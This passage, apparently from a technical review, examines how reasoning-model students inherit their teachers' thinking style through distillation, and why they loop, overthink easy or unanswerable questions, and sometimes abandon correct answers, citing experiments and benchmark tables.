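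It is still hard to tell whether these directions carry thinking style or length, because the two usually fall together when the teacher changes. The first series partly separates them. Between $\lambda = 0$ and 0.2, the training solutions halved in length but kept the chain-of-thought format, and students kept about half of the shared directions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the solutions shortened by a similar proportion and lost that format, and students kept less than a fifth of the directions.

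This suggests the directions carry more than length. But the evidence comes from only one series, and the teacher's hesitation had already fallen by more than two thirds in the first interval. Across all three series, changes in the students' updates followed the length of the training solutions at least as closely as they followed the presence of a chain of thought.

### What the inherited style does for the student

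Those students had at most a billion parameters and gained nothing from long traces. Larger students do gain, perhaps partly from the same hesitant, branching style. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on only 920 R1 traces, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023. About 15% of the traces had wrong answers, and they kept these. They compared the student with three models that other groups had trained from the same base with RL alone. The table gives percentage accuracy, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets.

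| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2 (13,975) | 60.0 (10,237) |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6 (7,916) | 48.7 (5,073) |
| ORZ-32B | 57,000 | 41.9 (10,174) | 57.7 (7,808) |
| SimpleRL-32B | 8,000 | 27.3 (1,182) | 48.4 (823) |
| Qwen2.5-32B base | – | 16.8 (1,148) | 34.9 (565) |

Training on just 100 of the traces was enough for the student to beat all three RL models on AIME 2025. Models have picked up the style from little data in other settings too. Other researchers have seen models use reflective phrases much more often after training on 8,000 long examples, and have lengthened a model's responses by fine-tuning it on 50 responses to unanswerable questions.

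The RL models mostly set out a plan and followed it step by step. Like R1, the distilled student tried an approach, expressed doubt about it and switched to another, and it used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" about as often as R1 did. Hu and colleagues call this flexible reasoning and argue that it helps when the right method is not clear at the start. Across the models, more changes of approach and more reflection went with higher scores, but this is only a correlation, and the higher-scoring models also tended to write more.

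To test how much the words themselves mattered, the researchers blocked the student from writing sixteen words and phrases, including "wait", "perhaps", "but" and "however". Its score fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH-500. The student still scored about the same as the best RL model on AIME 2024. An earlier version of the study, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), also counted how often the student changed approach or reflected. On AIME 2024, blocking the words reduced changes of approach from 7.9 to 4.4 per response and moments of reflection from 7.6 to 4.6, so more than half of each remained.

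The student sometimes got around the ban. On a problem about the largest four-digit number with a certain property, it began in English, then switched to Chinese to write that its method might be slow and there might be a better one. Later it used Chinese again to question its answer and ask whether a larger number could work. It had evidently learned to reconsider its work and could do so without the banned words, though it usually used them. The drop in score is harder to interpret, because banning "but" and "however" may hurt a model's reasoning in ways unrelated to reflection.

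When Hu and colleagues replaced R1's traces with responses from GPT-4o, which seldom reasons in this way, the student scored only 12.5% on AIME 2024, below the base model. GPT-4o also gets many more of these problems wrong, but its errors probably don't explain the result, because Li, Cao and colleagues found that wrong answers in the training traces do surprisingly little harm.

The researchers altered 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Some changes were to the content of individual steps, such as the numbers. Others deleted, shuffled or inserted steps but left the written solution after the trace intact. The table shows the student's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

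| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 |
| Unchanged | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers instead | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
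| A third of the steps deleted | 62.3 |
| Two thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted, strongest version | 44.5 |

The student kept most of its gain when the traces led to wrong answers or contained false arithmetic, but it lost all of it when the steps no longer followed from one another. It mainly learned how to organize an attempt: when to try something, how to respond to a dead end and how to return to an earlier point. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, removing 20% of the reflective sentences gave a lower score than removing half of them.

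A trace can contain many dispensable sentences and still depend on its larger structure. Li, Xi and colleagues randomly deleted single sentences or lines, and R1's traces could do without a tenth of them. Li, Cao and colleagues instead divided traces where the reasoning changed course, so each deletion removed a whole stretch of work.

A student can inherit the length of its teacher's traces without the skill. The clearest example is the student trained on traces with two thirds of their steps deleted. Compared with the starting model, it used reflective words 45 times as often and wrote nine times as many tokens, but its accuracy was three points lower.

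## Why students repeat themselves more than their teachers

Imitation explains why a student writes about as much as its teacher, but some students write far more because they repeat the same sentence or calculation over and over, often until they hit the token limit without answering. Researchers call this *looping*. Some students loop much more often than their teachers, so imitation alone can't explain it.

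### How often students loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured looping on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures, limiting each response to about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The table gives the results with greedy decoding.

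| Model | Source of its traces | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1 | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 4% |

The criterion is deliberately strict. A looser one, which counted any 10-token sequence that appeared ten times, raised QwQ-32B's rate to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a solution that kept reusing one algebraic expression.

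The OpenThinker3 rows compare students directly with their teacher. The R1 rows compare only students of different sizes, because the researchers did not test R1 itself. Most models looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest third. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was an exception. It often reached the answer, produced a statement that it would now write the answer out, and then repeated that statement indefinitely.

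*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, gives a cleaner comparison of sizes because its developers fine-tuned six models on almost the same data. Reasoning traces made up about half of the tokens in the responses they drew on. After supervised fine-tuning, the loop rate was 31.1% for the smallest model (0.9 billion parameters) and 5.4% for the largest (375 billion). The fine-tuning raised the average rate from 8.2% to 13.8%. These rates were measured at low temperatures and with a looser criterion for loops, so they aren't comparable with the AIME figures.

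In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) doubt that size or distillation matters much. They wrote 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of decimal places and logical paradoxes. R1's Qwen students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped on 62%, 56% and 50% of these tasks, and QwQ-32B looped on 30%. But a newer student, a Qwen3-8B model distilled from R1-0528, looped on only 15%.

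Those totals combine loops of digits with loops of sentences. Ordinary models fall into digit loops about as often as reasoning models do, but sentence loops occurred in 25% to 45% of the original R1 students' responses, compared with 6% of QwQ-32B's and less than 3% of those from ordinary instruction-tuned models. The original students therefore do repeat sentences more often, though the newer student shows that distillation doesn't always have this effect.

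### What a perfect copy would do

If a student gave every possible next token the same probability as its teacher, whatever text came before, it would produce each response as often as the teacher does at any temperature, including the looping ones. With greedy decoding, the two models would write identical text. A gap of 30% to 4% can therefore only come from differences between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, which Pipis and colleagues call errors in learning.

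In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B made such an error on a problem that pairs up the letters A to L at random, writes each pair as a two-letter word in alphabetical order, and sorts the six words. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly. It then explained several times, in slightly different words, that each word consists of its two letters in order, and finally repeated one such sentence until the end of its output.

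The researchers cut the response just before the last loop and had both models continue it. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five of its continuations and QwQ-32B in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations contained a key insight, such as that no pair can consist of two letters after G, compared with only one of the student's. The student could always restate the rule about alphabetical order, but it almost never found the step needed to advance the solution.

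### Steps the student cannot tell apart

A simplified decision shows how this leads to a loop. At some point in its traces, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restarts with probability 0.3. Each of $n$ candidate steps is the right one in an equal share of the problems. Restarting looks the same in every problem, so it is easy to learn.

Now take a student that cannot tell which problem calls for which step. It has to use the same probabilities everywhere: $q_0$ for restarting and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for the candidate steps. Its average loss is

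$$\ell = -0.3 \log q_0 - \frac{0.7}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another no longer helps. This requires $0.3/q_0$ to equal $(0.7/n)/q_i$ for every $i$. Since the probabilities must also add up to 1, the solution is

$$q_0 = 0.3, \qquad q_i = \frac{0.7}{n}$$

The student has learned the teacher's restart probability of 0.3 exactly, but it splits the remaining 0.7 equally among $n$ candidate steps forward. With two candidates, each gets 0.35, and greedy decoding still moves forward. With three, each gets about 0.233, so restarting becomes the most probable single action. Greedy decoding then restarts, returns to the same point and restarts again. The teacher would never restart under greedy decoding, because it gives the right step 0.7.

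Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. It requires both a hard step and an easy way to return to an earlier one, which traces full of rechecks and restatements often provide. Ordinary models train on responses with far fewer rechecks and restatements, which may be why most of them loop less.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a small, 85-million-parameter Transformer to find its way through a graph. A start node leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. At each node, the walks in the training data move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard, since every other node has a single way forward. With greedy decoding, the trained model mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of attempts, while picking a path at random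 would have succeeded in 20%.

Shortening the paths made the right choice easier to learn, and the looping almost disappeared, but it returned in smaller models. On a version with short paths, a 12-layer model never looped under greedy decoding. A two-layer model went back from the junction to the start about 10 times per attempt, and a one-layer model about 53 times. The two smaller models also overestimated the probability of restarting, which made the looping worse. These results fit the higher loop rates of small students.

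(In October 2026, the researchers retrained the graph models after a reader found an error in how the training code handled padding. Some details changed, but their main conclusions did not.)

### Mistakes that come back

Loops can arise even when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the teacher picks one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect student would give each path a probability of 0.2, but the trained model gave some paths slightly more than others. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so even a small preference makes the model take the same path each time it returns to the start.

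The model's errors mostly persisted from one visit to the next. If they had changed, it would eventually have tried all five paths. Its most probable choice was the same in 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, and its second choice was the same in 60%. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model was not just repeating its earlier actions. On average, it entered its most visited path about 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of attempts.

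OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions and the digits in the even positions must each add up to 18. It then left the last digit out of the even-position sum, which implied that this digit had to be 0, but the problem didn't allow 0. The model detected the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, then repeated this cycle about five more times.

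The match with the synthetic task is not exact, because here the teacher knew the way out. From the first contradiction, QwQ-32B corrected the mistake in all 50 sampled continuations at a temperature of 0.7, and the student in 19. Pipis and colleagues therefore tried a graph with ten paths, in which the teacher takes the right one half of the time and four wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. Once the student has tried a wrong path, it can recognize that path, but it may still be unable to tell the other nine apart. The best it can do is to give the familiar path 0.125 and each of the others

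$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{9} \approx 0.097$$

Greedy decoding then returns to the path that just failed. The trained model behaved this way, entering its most visited path about 17 times per attempt.

In the simpler five-path task, the researchers removed the problem by changing the training walks. They lowered by 0.1 the teacher's probability of choosing a path it had already visited. With greedy decoding, the student then always reached the goal and never repeated a path. They suggest that distillation traces could favor untried approaches in the same way, but they haven't tested this on a real reasoning model.

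### Why loops are hard to leave

Once a model starts repeating itself, each repetition makes the next one more likely. In both AIME examples, the probability of the model's top choice for the next token climbed towards 1 after the final loop began. Even a small amount of repetitive training data can produce this effect. When one in a thousand of the graph model's training walks was an endless loop, its probability of restarting also rose towards 1 as it kept restarting. Real models may pick up the same tendency from the few highly repetitive texts in their pretraining data.

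Duan and colleagues traced the growing confidence to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. R1's 14-billion-parameter student attended mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the latest 128 tokens. After a few repetitions, those 128 tokens contain little besides the repeated text. They also found that models repeat an idea in different words before they repeat a sentence exactly. By monitoring internal activations for this earlier stage, they predicted about three quarters of the R1 students' sentence loops, typically about 40 sentences in advance. The method also gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

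*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) calls a loop locked once the chance of escaping at each repetition is close to zero. Fewer than 1% of loops last for 50 repetitions if that chance is 10%, compared with about 95% if it is 0.1%.

### What a higher temperature fixes

At temperature 1, the student that gives restarting a probability of 0.3 and divides the other 0.7 among several steps forward no longer restarts every time. It moves forward 70% of the time, as its teacher does. Looping also largely disappeared from the real models as Pipis and colleagues raised the temperature. Many developers recommend a fairly high setting for this reason.

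But the student still can't identify the right step. An experiment on a five-path graph showed this. The teacher takes the correct path on half of its visits to the junction, takes a wrong path on 20%, and restarts on 30%. A student that can't distinguish the paths would take the correct one on only 14% of its visits, so it would need about seven visits on average, compared with two for a perfect learner. At temperature 1, the trained model took an average of 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal in only 72% of attempts, whereas the teacher almost always succeeded within the same limit.

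When the student's errors are small, a higher temperature is enough to bring its length close to the teacher's. In the five-path task with a teacher that chooses at random, the student averaged 29.6 steps at temperature 1 and the teacher 29.9. The OpenThinker3 students seem to make larger errors. At high temperatures they seldom looped, but they still wrote longer responses than their teacher, QwQ-32B. Some of a student's length therefore comes from making more attempts, because it is less likely to find the right step each time, and not from copying the teacher.

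Other fixes applied while a model is running also have drawbacks. DRY, a repetition penalty, makes a token less likely if it would continue a sequence that has already appeared. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* found that DRY lowered reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 points. The drop may be so large because a correct solution also has to repeat expressions and earlier results.

### From the graph to real models

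The graph task shows that these mechanisms can cause loops, but it is harder to tell how often they do so in real models. Each action in the graph is a single move with a known probability, whereas a step in a real trace can be worded in many ways, so Pipis and colleagues could not list the student's options or measure the probability of each. Their detailed evidence from real models comes from two problems.

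Neither mechanism fully explains one further result. In the problem about eight-digit numbers, the student eventually escaped its first loop but entered another, in which it listed the same sums of three digits over and over. When QwQ-32B continued from that point with greedy decoding, it got stuck in the same loop every time. Confused text can evidently make a stronger model loop too. This also matters for on-policy distillation, where the teacher has to score whatever the student writes.

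### Training a model out of its loops

A more direct approach is to correct the token that starts a loop. Liquid AI, which develops small language models, describes this method in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. Its engineers let a model generate responses at low temperature and find where the text begins to repeat. They then train the model to prefer other tokens that were already plausible under its own predictions at that point, while keeping the rest of its probabilities almost unchanged. In an early version of one of the company's models, which has 2.6 billion parameters, the most common first tokens of a loop included "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait".

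This training reduced the loop rate from 10.2% to 1.4% in that model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. *Jais 3* used the same method after SFT and reduced its average loop rate from 13.8% to 1.2%. The smallest model improved most, from 31.1% to 1.2%, and a later RL stage did not bring the loops back.

Benchmark scores also rose, although the method teaches no mathematics or programming. Liquid AI attributes the gain to responses that previously looped and now reach an answer. Once the loops were gone, both of its test models scored better with nearly greedy decoding than at temperature 1. High temperatures may therefore have seemed to help reasoning models partly because they prevent loops.

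The results are compatible with risk aversion. If restarting has a probability of 0.3 and each way forward has 0.14, a small change in the ranking is enough to stop greedy decoding from restarting every time. But the student still has to guess which way forward is right, so this training may do less to reduce the extra length that remains at higher temperatures.

### Students that never answer

Some responses go on endlessly without repeating the same text. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao et al., 2025) describes distilled models that keep reflecting until they run out of tokens. One was asked to say that its major was computer science without using the words "computer" or "science". It considered describing what it learned, then another angle, then another wording, but never gave an answer. The researchers call this "formalistic long-time thinking", meaning a small model copies the outward pattern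 of reflection without the reasoning behind it.

Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) saw a similar failure in *L0-Reasoning Bench* when they asked models to trace simple Python programs line by line at the recommended temperature of 0.6. R1's 7-billion-parameter student often failed to finish its thinking within the limit and got only 3.8% of the traces right, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 11.3%. The 14-billion-parameter student got 56.8%, against 23.7% for its ordinary counterpart. The smaller the Qwen student, the more it wrote, with an average of 3,344 thinking tokens at 7 billion parameters, 2,241 at 14 billion and 1,722 at 32 billion.

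Yin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using two ordinary models instead of a reasoning model to build solutions step by step in a search tree. One wrote most of the steps, the other checked them, and the search went back to an earlier step when an answer was wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on paths that led to correct answers.

Next they applied *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. This greatly increased the number of responses without an answer, so they added four remedies in turn:

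- using the shortest correct path as the better response in each pair;
- softening the training updates, to allow for pairs with the wrong preference;
- adding the ordinary SFT loss, so that the model would not forget its earlier training;
- ignoring the opening text that both responses in a pair share.

The table shows percentage accuracy and, in brackets, the percentage of responses without an answer. Blocksworld is a planning task about stacking blocks, and the last column shows how well the model follows instructions in English.

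| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | Blocksworld | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on search-tree data | 51.4 (5.4) | 15.0 (30.0) | 12.4 (1.8) | 76.6 (1.7) |
| + DPO | 41.8 (31.8) | 8.3 (55.0) | 2.0 (93.6) | 6.3 (90.9) |
| + shortest correct paths | 28.0 (46.4) | 6.6 (65.0) | 6.8 (44.6) | 44.7 (44.7) |
| + softer updates | 48.6 (15.0) | 15.0 (45.0) | 4.4 (47.4) | 66.4 (15.6) |
| + SFT loss | 48.6 (8.6) | 10.0 (31.7) | 8.6 (9.0) | 78.9 (1.9) |
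| + shared text ignored | 51.0 (5.8) | 8.0 (38.3) | 12.6 (10.2) | 77.2 (1.9) |

The remedies mostly repaired the damage from DPO. The final model did about as well as the SFT model on three of the tests and worse on AIME, and it still left more questions unanswered on AIME and Blocksworld. DPO doesn't always have this effect. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the loop rate of a small reasoning model fell from 15.0% after SFT to 4.3% after DPO and 0.4% after RL.

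The choice of training data made a larger difference. Training the same Llama model on Sky-T1, a public dataset of traces distilled from QwQ, lowered its score from 47.0% to 44.0% on MATH-500 and from 76.2% to 31.6% on English instructions. The researchers did not report how many of the Sky-T1 student's responses lacked an answer, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from endless reflection. They tested the DPO remedies only on the model trained on their own data, not on a student trained on a reasoning model's traces.

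## Overthinking on easy and unanswerable questions

A student trained on long traces might learn to reason at length when a problem calls for it, or it might learn to do so regardless of the problem. Students do adjust between benchmarks. Shmidman and colleagues' students, for example, wrote far more on MATH-500 than on the easier GSM8K. But benchmark averages don't show whether the harder questions within each benchmark got longer traces.

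### Trace length and human response times

One way to rank questions by difficulty without relying on a model is to time people answering them. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues found that R1 wrote longer traces for questions that took people longer. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, extended the comparison to 14 models: R1, DeepSeek-V3, six of R1's students and their six ordinary, instruction-tuned counterparts. The six tasks were sums written in digits, sums written in words, syllogisms, consistency checks on statements, problems about relations between things, and short stories that call for a judgment about causes. For each model and task, they computed

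$$r = \text{Corr}(\log C_i, \log T_i)$$

where $C_i$ is the number of tokens the model used on question $i$ and $T_i$ is the human response time. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the ordinary counterparts and only 0.34 for the students.

The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about someone who tries to copy the way people walk in the city of Handan and forgets how to walk normally. The researchers argue that students similarly copy the teacher's wordiness and lose their own ability to write an appropriate amount. They also tested this more directly by comparing each model's pattern of long and short responses within the tasks with R1's. The correlation was 0.32 for the students and 0.39 for the ordinary models, which had not trained on R1's traces. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but there is no sign that distillation brought the students closer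 to R1's pattern.

The researchers also claim that distillation multiplies the length of a model's responses by about 2.44 regardless of difficulty. Their calculation doesn't support this. They divided each model's average token count by its accuracy, then fitted a line through the origin to the students' values plotted against their counterparts'. An average doesn't show how a student divides its tokens among questions. Suppose an ordinary model writes 100 tokens on an easy question and 300 on a hard one, and gets both right. A student that also gets both right has a multiplier of 2.44 whether it writes 244 tokens on the easy question and 732 on the hard one, or 732 on the easy one and 244 on the hard one.

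A fixed multiplier would also contradict the main result. Since $\log(2.44\,C_i) = \log C_i + \log 2.44$, it would add the same constant to every logarithm and leave the correlation unchanged, so the students' correlation would be 0.53, the same as their counterparts', instead of 0.34.

The drop in correlation is harder to dismiss, but repetitive loops may have caused it. All 14 models ran at temperature zero, where R1's students often loop. A loop can extend the response to an easy question to the token limit, and a few responses that long are enough to weaken a correlation. The researchers do not report how many responses looped. The three largest students answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so few of their responses can have looped without reaching an answer.

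Some models still show the correlation at temperature zero. R1 reached 0.64, and Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found correlations from 0.24 to 0.91 for two gpt-oss models on the same six tasks. But a single greedy response may understate the correlation. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, timed 120 people as they chose between two explanations for events in a short story. Averaging 25 responses at the recommended temperature raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. R1's rise, from 0.33 to 0.37 with ten responses, could have been due to chance. Averaging also reduces random variation in length, so the change in temperature may explain only part of these increases. Neither study tested R1's students, so it is unclear how much of their deficit would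 remain with better sampling.

Human response time is also an imperfect standard for a model's trace length. All six student models got at least 95% of the sums right, so writing longer traces for the sums that slow people down would barely have improved their accuracy.

### Easy questions

A simpler test is to count tokens on questions that need hardly any thinking. In *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 such questions, called DUMB500, covering basic arithmetic, small talk, elementary programming and simple writing tasks. Models that wrote more tokens were no more accurate on the arithmetic and scored lower on the other three parts. The lower scores partly reflect the grading, because GPT-4o graded the small talk and writing tasks for conciseness, among other things.

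On three harder benchmarks, the same researchers compared each model's average response length with that of the shortest correct response any model gave to the question. Three of R1's students exceeded this minimum by 4,001 to 5,755 tokens, compared with 1,755 for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and fewer than 500 for the other ordinary models. A student's longest and shortest responses to the same question also differed by about 3,900 to 5,700 tokens on average, so one response per question is a poor guide to how a student allocates its thinking. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter student clearly wrote more on harder questions.

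In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) measured the length of models' thinking on arithmetic word problems sorted by school grade. The table gives the average in words, which is somewhat lower than the number of tokens.

| Model | Grade 1 | Grade 5 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 253 | 358 | 303 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57 | 102 | 99 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61 | 115 | 106 |
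| Qwen3-1.7B | 148 | 393 | 473 |
| Qwen3-8B | 267 | 589 | 682 |
| Qwen3-32B | 222 | 719 | 623 |

Except for the smallest, the models distilled from R1 produced short chains of thought on first-grade problems and somewhat longer ones on harder problems. Qwen3 models of similar size produced chains several times as long. The averages seem to cover only correct answers, so they probably exclude the distilled models' responses that never ended, but they show that a model distilled from R1 can reason briefly.

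This is very different from the thousands of tokens that Shmidman and colleagues' student models wrote on GSM8K after training on R1's traces. The training data may explain much of the difference. Shmidman and colleagues' traces all came from mathematics problems and were more than twice as long as DeepSeek's mathematics samples, and DeepSeek's set also included short general samples. A student can only learn to be brief on easy questions if its training data contains easy questions with brief responses. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the students also had different starting models and test settings.

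Models can also think too briefly. Zhang and colleagues asked models for the date a given number of days after another date, such as 3,674 days after February 26, 1068. R1's 32-billion-parameter student got only 3% of these questions right, and its correct responses averaged 174 words of thinking. Qwen3-32B got 83% right with about 3,700 words. When the interval was in years and months instead, the student got 99% right with only 60 words. It thought longer when the interval was in days, but apparently still far too briefly.

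Unnecessary thinking is clearest in the smallest model distilled from R1, which has 1.5 billion parameters. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made this model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". This saved about 1,000 tokens per response at each of five difficulty levels and barely changed accuracy. Responses to easy problems were shorter, so the saving was proportionally larger for them.

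### Questions with a missing premise

If a question cannot be answered, the best response is to notice this and stop. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested this with four sets of questions:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?";
- 300 elementary word problems, each paired with a question from a different problem;
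- 582 GSM8K problems with one necessary number removed;
- 58 problems from MATH-500 with one necessary condition removed.

The table compares R1 with its 32-billion-parameter student and an ordinary model of the same size. It gives the average response length in tokens and, in brackets, the percentage of unanswerable questions for which the response stated that information was missing.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 |
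|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, original | 246 | 519 | 1,226 |
| GSM8K, number removed | 219 (44.0) | 2,302 (24.6) | 3,246 (16.5) |
| MATH, original | 1,114 | 3,246 | 3,200 |
| MATH, condition removed | 525 (15.4) | 9,876 (5.8) | 7,268 (3.8) |
| Mismatched word problems | 128 (98.3) | 921 (88.3) | 1,996 (84.3) |
| Undefined formulas | 285 (44.0) | 12,911 (42.0) | 4,757 (6.0) |

Whether the student wrote more than its teacher depended on the question. It used less than half as many tokens as R1 on the original GSM8K problems and about the same number on the original MATH problems. But removing a number from the GSM8K problems made the student's responses 4.4 times as long, compared with 2.6 times for R1. On undefined formulas, the student wrote almost three times as much as R1. The ordinary model wrote less when a premise was missing.

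Looping may account for much of the extra length of the student's responses on the formulas, since Fan and colleagues also used greedy decoding. If looping responses ran to 32,768 tokens and the rest averaged R1's 4,757, loops in 29% of responses would produce the student's average. Pipis and colleagues measured a higher rate of looping for the same student on AIME problems. Loops also make the student's 42% abstention rate on the formulas uncertain, because GPT-4o judged from the last two paragraphs whether a response reported missing information or gave an answer, and a response cut off in a loop may do neither.

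The models often recognized that information might be missing but still wrote long responses. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the first paragraph in each response that expressed doubt about whether the question contained enough information. On the formulas, every response from R1 and its student expressed this doubt, usually in the first or second paragraph for the student. On the altered GSM8K problems, R1 expressed doubt in 95.5% of responses and the student in 83.3%, yet they usually went on to give an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but often don't state this in their responses.

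Another model fine-tuned on reasoning traces, s1.1-32B, was asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, with neither symbol defined. It wrote that it lacked context and that the question might be a trick, but then tried counting the letters in "gamma", using positions in the Greek alphabet, and looking for meanings in programming, chemistry and statistics. More than 70 paragraphs later, it settled on Greek numerals, in which gamma is 3 and xi is 60, and answered 63. Gemini 1.5, an ordinary model from Google, answered in a few paragraphs that the expression was incomplete.

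DeepSeek's training recipe may explain why students learn to overthink unanswerable questions. Declining to answer a mathematics problem earned no accuracy reward during RL, and DeepSeek kept only correct traces for distillation. Students therefore trained on many traces in which the model doubts its approach and eventually finds an answer, but on few, if any, mathematics traces in which it correctly concludes that no answer exists. Fan and colleagues instead blame weak limits on length during RL, and they think distillation passes the effects on to students.

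To test whether the behavior spreads through distillation, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's responses to the 50 undefined formulas, then tested it on GSM8K, which contains a very different kind of question. The model's responses became much longer on both the original problems and those with a number removed. They were also longer on the altered problems than on the originals, a gap the model had not shown before fine-tuning. The model also reported missing information less often.

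Fifty examples were enough to transfer the habit to new questions, and the student wrote the most when a premise was missing. It is less clear what in the examples caused this. R1 abstained on only 6% of the formulas, so nearly all the examples presumably showed a long search that ended in an invented answer. The researchers did not train a comparison model on 50 of R1's responses to ordinary problems, and that training might have lengthened the model's responses just as much.

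*AbstentionBench* (2025) found the same loss of abstention in full-scale reasoning models. It compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama student distilled from R1, and s1.1-32B, with the ordinary models they were built on. Reasoning training raised their accuracy on mathematics and science but made them worse at declining unanswerable questions. A system prompt that described when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, so the students had not entirely lost the ability to abstain.

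### Right answers that the model abandons

Overthinking wastes tokens, and it also lowers accuracy if the model reaches the right answer and then rejects it. Marjanović and colleagues suggested this as one reason why R1's longest traces do badly. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured how often models distilled from R1 reject right answers they have already reached.

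They had the 1.5-billion-parameter student solve MATH-500 problems at a temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, they copied the trace so far, closed the thinking in the copy and made the model answer, while the original trace continued. Let $\pi$ be the probability that this immediate answer is right, and $\Phi$ the probability that the final answer will be right if the model keeps thinking. Stopping raises expected accuracy by

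$$\pi - \Phi$$

so it helps only when $\pi$ is larger. A forecast of the final answer's correctness gives $\Phi$ alone, which isn't enough to decide whether to stop.

The researchers found 379 traces with a right answer at a checkpoint in the first 2,048 tokens. They generated four new continuations from the first such checkpoint in each trace. The immediate answer was right at all these points, so $\pi$ was 1. The continuations ended with the right answer 96.4% of the time, so further thinking lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer.

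In a larger set of 2,936 traces, 3.4% had the right answer at an early checkpoint but ended with a wrong one. Ten of the 367 problems accounted for 40% of these cases. The rate was also 3.4% for the 7-billion-parameter student. It was 1.9% for Qwen3.5-2B, a model from 2026, but the samples were too small to show that the newer model loses right answers less often.

The study offers another explanation for why accuracy seems to fall as thinking continues. Among traces still running, accuracy fell after about 2,000 tokens, mainly because the traces that finished early were disproportionately correct. But when the same traces were followed over time, the immediate answers of those still running improved between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, by a total of 8.5 points for the smaller student and 20.0 points for the larger one.

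Continued thinking can even protect a right answer. At 90 points where the smaller student had the right answer, the researchers inserted a false statement that it had made an error, along with a wrong answer presented as correct. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when made to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, almost the same as the 94.4% without the false correction.

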